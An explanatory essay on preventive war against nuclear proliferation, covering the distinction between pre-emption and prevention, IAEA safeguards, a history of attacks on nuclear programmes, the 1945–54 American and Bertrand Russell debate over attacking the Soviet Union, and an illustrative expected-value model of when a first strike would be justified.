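# Preventive War and Nuclear Non-Proliferation: Could Stopping a Rival's Bomb Justify Attacking First?

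## Preventive war, pre-emptive attack and how states get the bomb

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. Governments reasoned this way long before 1945. German leaders were willing to fight in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to grow too strong to beat within a few years. While the United States held a nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, some American officers, officials and scientists argued for attacking the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended, but the United States never did. Similar arguments were later made about China in the early 1960s, then about Iraq and North Korea, and most recently about Iran, whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

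Fighting a country without nuclear weapons is less dangerous than fighting one that has them, so a state that expects to fight anyway may prefer to do it early. This reasoning can fail because the later war may never come, or because the early attack may not keep the rival from getting the bomb.

### Striking sooner and striking first

A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, distinguishes this from a preventive attack by timing. A state that pre-empts wants to strike first rather than second, while one that attacks preventively is motivated by "the desire to fight sooner rather than later", usually because the military balance is about to shift in the enemy's favour.

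The standard example of pre-emption is the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Israel struck the Egyptian air force because it believed its Arab neighbours were close to launching a coordinated assault. RAND calls this arguably the only unambiguously pre-emptive war of the previous hundred years, though some writers call it preventive because they doubt that Egypt was going to attack. The usual example of prevention is Israel's raid in June 1981 on Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no bomb and was not preparing to attack Israel that summer, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Saddam Hussein might have bombs some years later.

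Israel needed different knowledge for the two decisions. In 1967 the Egyptian aircraft and tanks already existed and Israeli intelligence could count them; the hard part was judging whether Egypt meant to use them within days. In 1981 Israel had to forecast whether the reactor would lead to a weapon, how soon, and what an Iraqi government would do with one. RAND points out that such forecasts rest mostly on a general view of a regime or its leader, because no document or troop movement yet exists that could settle the matter. Governments considering prevention also tend to require less certainty. They may act because they think the rival might attack and the risk is too great to accept, even if they don't think it will.

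Pre-emptive and preventive wars also differ in how much choice the attacker has. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007), the strategist Colin Gray writes that a pre-emptor responds to a war that the enemy has already decided on, while a preventive war is "a war of discretion". A state facing a distant danger can still negotiate, build up its own forces, find allies, wait and see, or rely on deterrence, which means threatening a response that would hurt the rival more than it could gain by attacking. International law partly reflects this difference, since pre-emption has been far more readily accepted as self-defence than prevention has. Gray thinks preventive attacks are occasionally right, but he says bluntly that when a state attacks before a danger has matured, nobody will ever find out whether the war was necessary.

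### Why the terms run together

Some of the confusion between preventive and pre-emptive attack is honest, because both are offensive acts with a defensive purpose and the features that separate them do not always occur together. At Osirak, the threat was years away, but Israeli planners felt the time pressure that normally goes with pre-emption because they wanted to bomb the reactor before it started up. Bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. This pressure came from a shrinking opportunity to attack, which is easy to mistake for an imminent threat. RAND uses "anticipatory attack" as an umbrella term for the whole range, partly because of cases like this one.

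The rest of the confusion is more political. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government promised in its 2002 National Security Strategy to take "preemptive" action against terrorists and hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction, even when the threat was not yet imminent. Under the older definitions, acting before a threat is imminent is preventive. Gray was unsure whether the misuse was deliberate, but he complained that the debate that followed was about pre-emption, the one concept nobody disputes. Governments still favour the more respectable word. Israeli officials described the June 2025 attack on Iran as pre-emptive, and the American and Israeli governments used similar language in February 2026. Whether an attack is actually pre-emptive depends on what the attacker knew about the other side's plans.

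In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines prevention narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power, and says he can think of no war in which that motive was sufficient by itself. He prefers to speak of a preventive motive, which may be stronger or weaker in a given decision, rather than classify wars as preventive or not. Levy and RAND agree on the facts of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 but differ over which motive to put first. Levy calls it a good example of a gamble driven by the expectation of decline. RAND does not count it as preventive war, arguing that Japan wanted to stop the American fleet from obstructing its conquests in South-East Asia.

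### From one air raid to a war of conquest

Preventive attacks vary widely in size. RAND counts the 1990 killing of Gerald Bull, an engineer who was developing a giant gun for Iraq, as an anticipatory attack of the smallest sort. The raid on Osirak killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which RAND also classes as preventive, overthrew a government and led to years of occupation. The atomic war against the Soviet Union that some Americans proposed in the late 1940s would have been larger still.

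An argument that justifies a raid may not justify an invasion, and vice versa. A raid requires little from the attacker but leaves the rival government in place, free to rebuild. An invasion can in principle remove the government that wanted the bomb, but it requires vastly more. Gray favours raids for this reason and advises against trying to remake foreign societies by force. However, the attacker does not fully control which of the two it gets. Levy notes that a limited strike can turn into all-out war if the target answers with force, so the case for a raid has to account for that risk.

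Levy also explains why nuclear programmes attract preventive thinking more than a rival's growing economy does. Most shifts in power are gradual, and a declining state can adjust to them. A nuclear weapon shifts power suddenly, and Levy calls the nuclear threshold the clearest example of a line whose crossing may trigger an attack. There are also usually facilities to bomb before the weapon is built.

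### What a weapons programme consists of

A state that wants a usable nuclear weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), a device that can make the material explode, and a way to deliver the device, such as an aircraft or a missile. The fissile material is the hardest part to obtain.

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in reactor fuel and weapons. Enrichment raises that share, today usually in gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at high speed. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, gives the usual levels as under 5 per cent for power stations, 20 per cent for some research reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons. The same centrifuges can produce all three, which is why an enrichment plant built for fuel worries neighbouring states.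 Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a separate chemical plant then has to extract it from the spent fuel.

Most of this work is industrial. Reactors need cooling and power lines, and large enrichment plants need halls full of machinery, though a state can bury the halls. A programme that depends on a single such site has what analysts call a chokepoint. Fuhrmann observes that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility, so Israel needed to destroy only one target in each country. When he wrote, Iran had at least half a dozen sites that an attacker would probably have had to hit, including two enrichment plants.

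Enriched uranium can survive the bombing of the centrifuges that produced it, because it takes up much less space than the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activities, estimates that Iran's stockpile includes about 441 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That amount can be moved or buried, and enriching it to weapons grade would take little further work.

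Turning fissile material into a weapon is a separate task with its own timeline, and outsiders see less of it. It requires specialists, laboratories and testing, but nothing on the scale of an enrichment plant. American estimates for Iran, collected by the Congressional Research Service, show how much the two timelines can differ. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A State Department official estimated in 2022 that the remaining work on the weapon would take about a year, and the top US general estimated several months in 2023. Headlines about a country being "a week from the bomb" usually refer only to the time needed to produce the material.

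All of this depends on knowledge, which sits in people's heads and files and which no air force can destroy, although states have killed scientists in the attempt. Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers limited its centrifuges and stockpile so that it would have needed at least a year to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. After the United States left the agreement, Iran broke those limits and ran more advanced centrifuges. American officials then judged that returning to the limits would no longer restore the full year, because Iranian engineers had learned too much. Bombing can destroy buildings and equipment, but it also leaves knowledge in place, so it delays a weapon rather than ruling one out. The delay is the time an attack adds before the target could have a weapon, compared with what would have happened without the attack.

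### What safeguards do

Because so much of the equipment has civilian uses, someone has to check what states do with it. The IAEA, founded in 1957, does this through safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the legal basis for most safeguards. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and obliges every other member to forgo nuclear weapons and open all its nuclear material to inspection.

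The IAEA compares the core of its inspection work to auditing a bank. A state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors check the state's records against this declaration, then count and weigh items and measure their radiation. They also check that a plant matches the drawings the state submitted. They use cameras and seals to monitor sites between visits, and swabs of dust can reveal traces of undeclared material.

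Inspectors are better at checking the nuclear material a state declares than at finding what it hides. Iraq ran a clandestine weapons programme while it was a treaty member. The discovery of that programme in the early 1990s, along with problems with North Korea's declarations and South Africa's disclosure of a secret arsenal, led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. States may decline the protocol. The IAEA reported that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had one in force in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those states, but could confirm this only for declared material in another 61.

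Safeguards can provide a warning, but they cannot physically stop a government that has decided to build a weapon. They also depend on inspectors being in the country. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the strikes of June 2025. A year later, Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* that the agency could not say how large Iran's stock of enriched uranium was or where Iran kept it.

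### Who got the bomb, and who attacked or thought about it

The years below are those of the first nuclear test, except for Israel and South Africa, where they are estimates.

- **1945:** United States
- **1949:** Soviet Union
- **1952:** United Kingdom
- **1960:** France
- **1964:** China
- **About 1967:** Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons
- **1974:** India, which called the test peaceful and tested weapons in 1998
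- **About 1980:** South Africa, which dismantled its few weapons around 1990
- **1998:** Pakistan, which could probably have assembled a weapon some years earlier
- **2006:** North Korea

In the next list, most of the attacks and plans up to 2007 come from Fuhrmann, and the entries on the earliest American debate and the 2003 invasion come from RAND. The names of the sites hit in June 2025 come from *Iran*, a country profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* (2026) covers the later war. Several attacks, including those in Norway and at Bushehr, took place during wars that had begun for other reasons.

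| Date | Attacker or would-be attacker | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Attacked |
| 1945–55 | United States | Soviet Union | Considered |
| 1963–64 | United States | Chinese nuclear sites | Considered |
| 1967 | Egypt | Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site | Considered |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | Chinese nuclear sites | Considered |
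| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa's Y Plant | Considered |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Attacked |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Attacked |
| 1982–87 | India | Kahuta enrichment plant, Pakistan | Considered |
| 1984 | Pakistan | Indian nuclear sites | Considered |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Unfinished Bushehr power station, Iran | Attacked |
| 1991 | United States | Iraqi nuclear sites | Attacked |
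| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona, Israel | Attacked; missiles missed |
| 1991 | South Korea | Yongbyon, North Korea | Considered |
| 1993 | United States | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | Attacked |
| 1994 | United States | North Korean nuclear sites | Considered |
| 1998 | United States and Britain | Iraqi weapons sites | Attacked |
| 2003 | United States and allies | Iraq | Invaded |
| 2007 | Israel | Reactor at al Kibar, Syria | Attacked |
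| June 2025 | Israel and United States | Iranian sites, including Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow | Attacked |
| From 28 February 2026 | United States and Israel | Iran, including nuclear sites | Attacked |

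## The case for attacking the Soviet Union, and its rejection in Washington, 1945 to 1954

Between 1945 and the early 1950s, a small number of Americans and Britons argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to. They reasoned that war between the two countries was likely sooner or later, and that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb would end within a few years. War would be far more destructive once both sides had the bomb, so if it was coming anyway, they thought it better to fight soon.

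### Who made the argument

In *Nuclear Monopoly*, the political scientist George Quester counted among the advocates the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill, the physicist Leo Szilard, the mathematician John von Neumann and Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project. In *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of the book, Blackwell adds the American political writer James Burnham, author of *The Struggle for the World* (1947). The advocates did not all share the same premises. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) reports that Groves predicted the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before 1965, if ever, which would have left little reason to hurry.

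The most quoted line from this period is von Neumann's: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He reportedly went on in the same way about the hour of the day. The remark expresses impatience but gives no argument for attacking. It is also second-hand. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, traces it through two later books to an article by the journalist Clay Blair in *Life*, published in February 1957, the month von Neumann died. Most writers date the remark to 1950, which would place it after the first Soviet test, in August 1949, had ended the American nuclear monopoly.

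Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the US Air War College from 1947, argued that most bombers would get through to their targets, so the only defence was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes a 1947 report on the air war against Japan, written mainly by Anderson, in which building a force meant for America's eventual destruction counts as "an overt act of war" and destroying that force first "is defensive action and not aggression". This definition removes the difference between preventive and pre-emptive attack by treating a rival that is arming as if it had already struck, and applying it requires knowing what the rival's force is for.

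### The premises

Russell set out the fullest case, and he thought war was likely because of what had happened in the 1930s. He had supported appeasing Hitler and later decided he had been wrong. In 1946 he wrote that giving way to a power like the Soviet Union encourages it to demand more, until one demand is intolerable and war follows. In a private letter of September 1945 he said Stalin had inherited Hitler's ambition for world dictatorship.

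The American diplomat George Kennan saw the Soviet government differently. In a 1947 article he argued that Soviet leaders thought communism was bound to win and so felt no need to rush. He recommended patient containment of Soviet expansion and warned that open threats could push Moscow into a position where it "cannot afford to yield" even when yielding was sensible. If Kennan was right, war was much less likely than Russell supposed, and an ultimatum was a poor way to get agreement. Blitz defends Russell on most points but considers his failure to address Kennan's analysis a weakness.

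The argument also works only if winning the war would settle the matter, an assumption its supporters seldom spelled out. Quester doubted it, judging that a preventive war would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to the problem of nuclear weapons. Russell's answer was that the victors would set up a world government, which alone would hold the decisive weapons. Lippincott, in *Russell's leviathan*, traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought people could escape civil war only by submitting to a single overwhelming power. Russell applied this to states. Anderson's version has nothing comparable, so even after a successful raid on Soviet bomb plants, the United States would have had to watch for new ones.

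### The Baruch Plan

Russell usually argued for an ultimatum rather than a surprise attack, and he later said he had meant it to demand that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining, and its inspectors could enter any country. No great power could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The plan went much further than the IAEA's later safeguards, which leave nuclear plants under national control.

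The Soviet government wanted the weapons banned before controls were set up, the reverse of Baruch's plan, and it insisted on keeping the veto. Under Baruch's terms it would have had to admit foreign inspectors and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The commission approved the plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement it was never carried out.

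Russell first published his proposal in *Cavalcade* magazine in October 1945, eight months before Baruch presented his plan, although he later suggested that it began with the Baruch Plan. In the 1945 version, the Soviet Union had to join a world confederation or face war. Lackey argues that this ultimatum required Moscow to give up its sovereignty, which all but removed the difference between a conditional call for war and an unconditional one. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, replies that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept its socialist system. That correction is fair, but the Soviet government might still have considered this a serious loss, because an invasion had killed more than twenty million of its people only a few years earlier.

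### What Russell said, and when

The dates matter because Russell's view changed within a few years, and both his critics and his defenders have tended to focus on what he said at one moment. Most of the entries below come from Perkins.

| Date | Where | What Russell said | Would Moscow give way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1945 | Letter to Gamel Brenan | Only an American war on Russia could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it | Not discussed |
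| 20 October 1945 | *Cavalcade* magazine | Russia must join a world confederation or face a justified war | Perhaps, after hesitating |
| 3 December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | Tell Russia to join an alliance or "we shall go to war with you" | He was inclined to think so |
| January 1948 | *New Commonwealth*, printing a 1947 speech | Insist on atomic control "to the point of going to war" | "Highly probable" |
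| 6 March 1948 | *The New Leader* | Make the threat | "No opinion" |
| May 1948 | Letter to Walter Marseille | War would be worth its price | Not "without war" |
| 20 November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | Strengthen the West; if war must come, better before the Soviet bomb | Unclear |
| 3 September 1949 | *The New Leader* | Insist on control, "even to the point of war, if necessary" | More likely if the West was plainly stronger |

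The *Cavalcade* article is more aggressive than Russell's later summaries of his position. He set four conditions for a justified war: the country could not be persuaded to join a world government peacefully, the war could be won without complete exhaustion, the world government would be democratic, and the purpose was to make future wars less likely. He thought these conditions would be met if the Soviet Union still refused to join after time to reflect. He then added, "A casus belli would not be difficult to find," which suggests he did not expect the threat of war to be enough. But the article also offers a milder alternative, in which the United States keeps its monopoly and protects any country that joins its alliance and forgoes the bomb. Perkins points out that this looks much like NATO, which was founded four years later.

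Russell lost confidence in the threat in early 1948, after Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. In an article that April, he ranked an agreement to divide the world into two zones as the best possible future, and a war soon, ending in American victory, as the second best. He thought the agreement unlikely and expected the war, but the Cold War turned out to be fairly close to the division he preferred.

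Russell's letter the next month to Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, is the most damaging document. "Communism must be wiped out," he wrote, and he did not think the Russians would yield without a war. He expected that war to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but still thought it worth fighting. In public he had been saying that a war fought during the monopoly might be short enough to avoid utter ruin. The third premise requires war now to be far less destructive than war later, and in private Russell had stopped believing that the damage from war now would be limited. He even gave a reason to wait, saying the gain would be immeasurable if the West could use the time to make its lines in Germany and Italy defensible.

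The Westminster School talk caused the public row. In it, Russell mainly recommended strengthening the Western alliance and hoping that the Russians would see that they could not win a war. Then someone asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war. According to the printed report, Russell gave three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He found submission unthinkable, and the choice between the two wars seemed clear to him.

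In a much-repeated line, the newspaper *Reynolds News* quoted Russell as saying that the West must either fight Russia before it had the bomb or lie down and be governed. Russell denied saying this, and Blitz found it in neither the typescript nor the published text, although two biographers, Caroline Moorehead and Ray Monk, print it as genuine. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, heard the talk as a schoolboy and remembered a plain call for an American nuclear attack. When Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, pointed to the "if" in Russell's statement, Lawson answered that Russell had expected Soviet policy to continue. Lawson misremembered the words, but his reply has some force, because the condition is a weak defence if Russell expected it to be met.

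### Is threatening war the same as advocating it?

Perkins separates an unconditional proposal, that the West should attack, from a conditional one, that it should attack unless Moscow accepts international control. He then divides the conditional proposal by whether the speaker expects the threat to work. From 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly backed a threat that he thought would probably succeed. The Marseille letter is the only place where he backed one that he thought would fail. Perkins finds no point at which Russell proposed an unconditional attack. Perkins thinks the speaker's expectation matters morally, because someone who expects the threat to work does not expect to cause a war.

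Blitz does not count any of Russell's public statements as advocacy of preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, rather than to a prosecutor who later asks the court to impose it. On this reading, Russell used the threat of war to seek international control. Blitz also draws on the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that it can be right to threaten something it would be wrong to do.

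The two scholars disagree less than it first appears. Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, a reply to Blitz, says he does not much mind which label people use. He objects that Blitz's summary of the policy ends with the West making a threat, when Russell meant the West to go to war if Moscow refused. Perkins is right about this. Hare's point helps a person who is bluffing or would reconsider before acting, but Russell said in 1959 that he had been prepared to act. The comparison with a police officer is also poor, because a court would still have to decide whether to execute the suspect, whereas only a change of mind in Washington could have prevented the bombing of Soviet cities once Moscow had rejected the ultimatum.

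The conditional proposal was better than the unconditional one only to the extent that the threat was likely to work, and Russell had weak grounds for thinking it would. In a 1947 speech he called Soviet agreement highly probable, but in November of that year he wrote to Albert Einstein that frightening Russia offered only a slender hope of peace. Einstein preferred to invite the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it declined, to form one without it while leaving it free to join later. Blitz rightly objects that this postponed the main difficulty, but Einstein's plan did not commit anyone to war if the Soviet Union refused.

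### The denials and the 1959 admission

Russell wrote to *The Observer* within days of the Westminster talk to say that he had not urged immediate war. In 1951 he told the *New Statesman* that at the time of the Baruch Plan he had thought threats might induce the Russians to accept it. In October 1953 he wrote to *The Nation* that the story of his supporting a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention".

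These statements are roughly accurate if "preventive war" means attacking without first making an offer. But Russell's accounts of himself became less reliable after Marseille published the May 1948 letter in 1954. He said he had forgotten ever favouring a policy of threats, which is hard to believe because his 1953 letter referred readers to the 1951 letter in which he had admitted it.

On 4 March 1959 John Freeman asked Bertrand Russell in a BBC television interview whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," Russell said. *The Listener* printed the exchange on 19 March. Russell's sentence often appears alone, as it does in *Safety and survival*, a letter to *The Spectator* by the British scientist and wartime intelligence officer R. V. Jones (1996). Russell went on to say that he had not advocated a nuclear war. He had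 wanted to put great pressure on Russia to accept the Baruch proposal, and had thought it might be necessary to go to war if Russia kept refusing. Freeman asked whether he would really have used the bombs. Russell said he would, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

Russell's biographers Ronald Clark and Ray Monk see this as a cover-up. Blitz thinks Russell was old, tired of a question he had already answered, and confused about his own record. Perkins suspects that Russell was drawing attention away from the Marseille letter, which could have hurt his standing as a leader of the campaign against nuclear weapons. Perkins's explanation is a guess about motive, but it fits the pattern best, since Russell always described the letter afterwards as though he had expected the Russians to yield.

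### From the Pentagon to the newspapers

American officers were meanwhile writing plans for a war with the Soviet Union. Gentile, who studied the planning papers, describes Broiler and its predecessor Pincher as plans for fighting a war with an early atomic air offensive against Soviet industry. Perkins cites Broiler and another plan, Trojan, as evidence that the Defense Department itself favoured a surprise attack. That claims too much, because a plan for how to bomb a country is not a recommendation to start a war. Gentile does find that the idea of striking first suited the airmen's theory of war, but that preventive war never became official policy.

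The case for attacking first came closest to reaching the president through a report on the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific. The evaluation board, under Karl Compton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in December 1947 that offensive action would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. The board wanted the country to redefine aggression so that its forces could act before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that the president should consider the change and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. In his covering letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal referred to a law making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack, although the word normally means a response to an attack that has already happened.

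President Truman did not take up the idea of attacking the Soviet Union first. He wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against treating this remark as a full account of the late 1940s, when American planners thought more about winning a war than deterring one.

The argument reached the newspapers in August 1950, two months into the Korean War. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told an audience at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", as Gentile quotes him. Time's *Background For War* (1950) has the harsher "instituting ... a war of aggression for peace", but it omits some words, so Gentile's version is safer to quote. Soon afterwards Anderson said in an interview that, given the order, "I can break up Russia's five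 A-bomb nests in a week." The Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post.

By then the Soviet Union had the bomb, so supporters of an attack could no longer offer a one-sided atomic war. They could argue only that the American lead would never be larger. *Time* put their case fairly: the Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to wreck American industry, and beyond a certain number, more American bombs would not help. The magazine replied that Anderson's "nests" had to mean factories, because he could not expect to hit the bombs that the Soviet Union had already made and hidden, which it put at probably between ten and sixty. While the two sides exchanged atomic blows, the Red Army would take Western Europe, which was worth more to Moscow than everything the United States could destroy in Russia.

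### Why Washington said no

The government had considered preventive war in secret before Matthews spoke. In April 1950 a group of State and Defense Department officials finished the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a review of American strategy that called for a large military build-up. *NSC 68* took the Soviet threat as seriously as any advocate of preventive war did, but still rejected attacking first. It judged that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Kremlin capitulate, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia.

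In the passage that Blitz quotes, the paper then says that Americans would probably support the war effort but that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many would doubt that the war was just or that their government had tried in good faith for a settlement. Even more people abroad would share these doubts, especially in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation. It would then be hard to build a satisfactory international order, and military victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict. This last point answers Russell more directly than it answers Anderson, because Russell justified the war entirely by the order that would follow it.

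The idea came back under Eisenhower, as both countries developed hydrogen bombs. In September 1953 he wrote privately to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that an endless arms race might force the United States to ask whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs briefed him on a proposal to consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the country's founding principles. In August Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

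The formal rejection came that December in NSC 5440, a draft of the government's basic security policy (National Security Council, 1954). NSC 5440 identified only two ways to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, an agreement or large-scale military action. It rejected starting such action as unacceptable to the United States and its main allies, and stated that America and its partners "must reject the concept of preventive war", along with anything done to provoke one. That left only an agreement, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) had already said that they expected any disarmament agreement with Moscow to harm American security, which helps explain why they pressed for something more forceful.

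Washington had settled the question of preventive war by the end of 1954. In the minutes of the National Security Council (1954) meeting of 21 December, Dulles said that "of course we have ruled out preventive war", and Treasury Secretary George Humphrey said that it was obviously out. Dulles spent more time on measures just short of it. He said that trying to break China and Eastern Europe away from Moscow would probably bring on a general war, and that even if it succeeded peacefully, the Soviet Union would still have its bombs. He raised the same objection to an ultimatum threatening war if Moscow tried to take over another free country, such as Vietnam or Finland. Either course would cost the United States its allies. Russell's ultimatum had been aimed at the bombs, but it would have caused the same trouble with the allies, who were nearest to the Red Army.

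Eisenhower had not entirely dropped the idea. When Humphrey proposed giving up much of southern Asia, the president replied that doing so would force the United States to resort to preventive war. He seems to have seen preventive war as something a country is driven to after retreating too many times.

Historians disagree about how much morality influenced the decision. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, concludes that the most important reason the United States never used its nuclear monopoly was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Quester also argued that a liberal democracy could not have begun a war of mass destruction in cold blood. NSC 68 partly supports this view. The papers of 1954 focus less on conscience and more on allies, and on whether force would achieve anything short of a general war. The moral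 and practical reasons are hard to separate, since the allies' objections were partly moral and losing the allies would have been a military disaster.

NSC 5440 accepted most of the advocates' premises. It expected that within about five years the Soviet Union would be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States, and that a total war would then threaten the survival of Western civilisation. But it judged a deliberate Soviet attack unlikely as long as American forces stayed strong, and it expected fear of destruction to restrain both sides. The advocates had treated the chance of war as more or less fixed, while the planners thought war would become less likely as it became more destructive. They still worried about miscalculation and about crises that neither side intended. Jones remembered a similar feeling among some in British intelligence that "somehow, the world seemed safer"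 when they learned in August 1953 of the Soviet thermonuclear explosion.

The National Security Council adopted the final version of the policy in January 1955. A Council report from the end of the decade repeated that preventive war was not acceptable and named a safeguarded arms control agreement as one alternative for reducing the threat.

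## The expected-value calculation

The advocates of preventive war and the planners who rejected it in 1954 disagreed about how likely a later war was and how much of the danger an attack would remove. One can therefore express their dispute as a comparison of expected losses. An expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-ten chance of 50 million deaths is an expected loss of 5 million.

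### The terms

The comparison needs six quantities:

- **R** is the expected loss if the rival gets the bomb.
- **W** is the loss from the attack itself, including retaliation and the chance that a raid grows into a war.
- **N** is the cost of the precedent, meaning the extra wars that become likely elsewhere once a state has attacked on these grounds.
- **s** is the chance that the attack works, in the sense of destroying what it was meant to destroy.
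- **q** is the share of R that a working attack removes. It would be 1 if the danger ended for good, and it is small if the rival soon rebuilds or if other states arm.
- **A** is the extra loss if an attacked rival gets the bomb anyway, perhaps because it is now more hostile.

Without an attack, the expected loss is R. With one, the attacker incurs W + N whatever happens. If the attack works, a part of the old danger equal to (1 − q) × R remains. If it fails, all of R remains and A is added to it. Weighting these two results by s and 1 − s, and then subtracting R from both sides, gives the condition under which attacking is better:

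W + N < s × q × R − (1 − s) × A

The left side is what the attack costs, and the right side is the loss it can be expected to avert.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. The American judge Richard Posner (2004), in *Posner [Chicago]: Preventive War* compares costs and benefits "to the nation", which would leave the enemy's dead out of W. In the war Orvil Anderson had in mind, most of the dead would probably have been Soviet citizens, so counting only national losses would have made it look much less harmful. The example below counts losses on all sides.

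### An illustrative example

The numbers here are illustrative, and N and A are zero at first. Suppose the rival's bomb brings a 1 per cent risk each year of a nuclear war that would kill 300 million people, and attacking first would kill 20 million. The chance of avoiding that war for 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 per cent, so the chance of having it is 39.5 per cent and R is about 118 million deaths.

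| Yearly risk of war | R (millions) | s | q | Deaths averted (millions) | Deaths from the attack (millions) | Attack justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 118 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 85 | 20 | Yes |
| 1% | 118 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 18 | 20 | No |
| 0.1% | 15 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 20 | No |

The first two rows differ only in the estimates of how well the attack works. The danger from the rival and the casualties from the attack are the same in both. In the last row, the attack works perfectly but still fails the test because the danger it removes is smaller than the harm it does.

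A q of 0.8 is hard to reach with an attack that only delays the rival. If bombing postpones the rival's weapon by ten years, the risk runs for 40 of the 50 years instead of all 50, and expected deaths fall from about 118 million to 99 million. That makes q about 0.16. Even if such an attack were certain to work, it would avert 19 million deaths and cause 20 million. For q to reach 0.8, the delay would have to last about 42 years.

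Posner points out that future losses may count for less than present ones, though he is less sure of this for non-financial losses. Discounting later deaths by 3 per cent a year would cut R in the first row from 118 million to about 65 million. The attack would still pass, but by a much smaller margin.

### When a failed attack makes things worse

If a rival that survives an attack and then builds its bomb is twice as dangerous, the yearly risk of war is 2 per cent rather than 1. The chance of war over 50 years then rises to about 64 per cent and the expected deaths to 191 million, which makes A about 72 million.

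This hardly affects the attack in the first row. It fails only one time in ten, so A takes about 7 million off the 85 million deaths averted. The attack in the second row fails half the time, and A takes off 36 million. The result is minus 18 million, so the attack would add to the expected deaths from nuclear war, besides killing 20 million people directly. A can also reverse a favourable answer. With s at 0.5 and q at 0.8, the attack averts 47 million deaths if A is zero, which is more than the 20 million it kills, but only 11 million once A is included.

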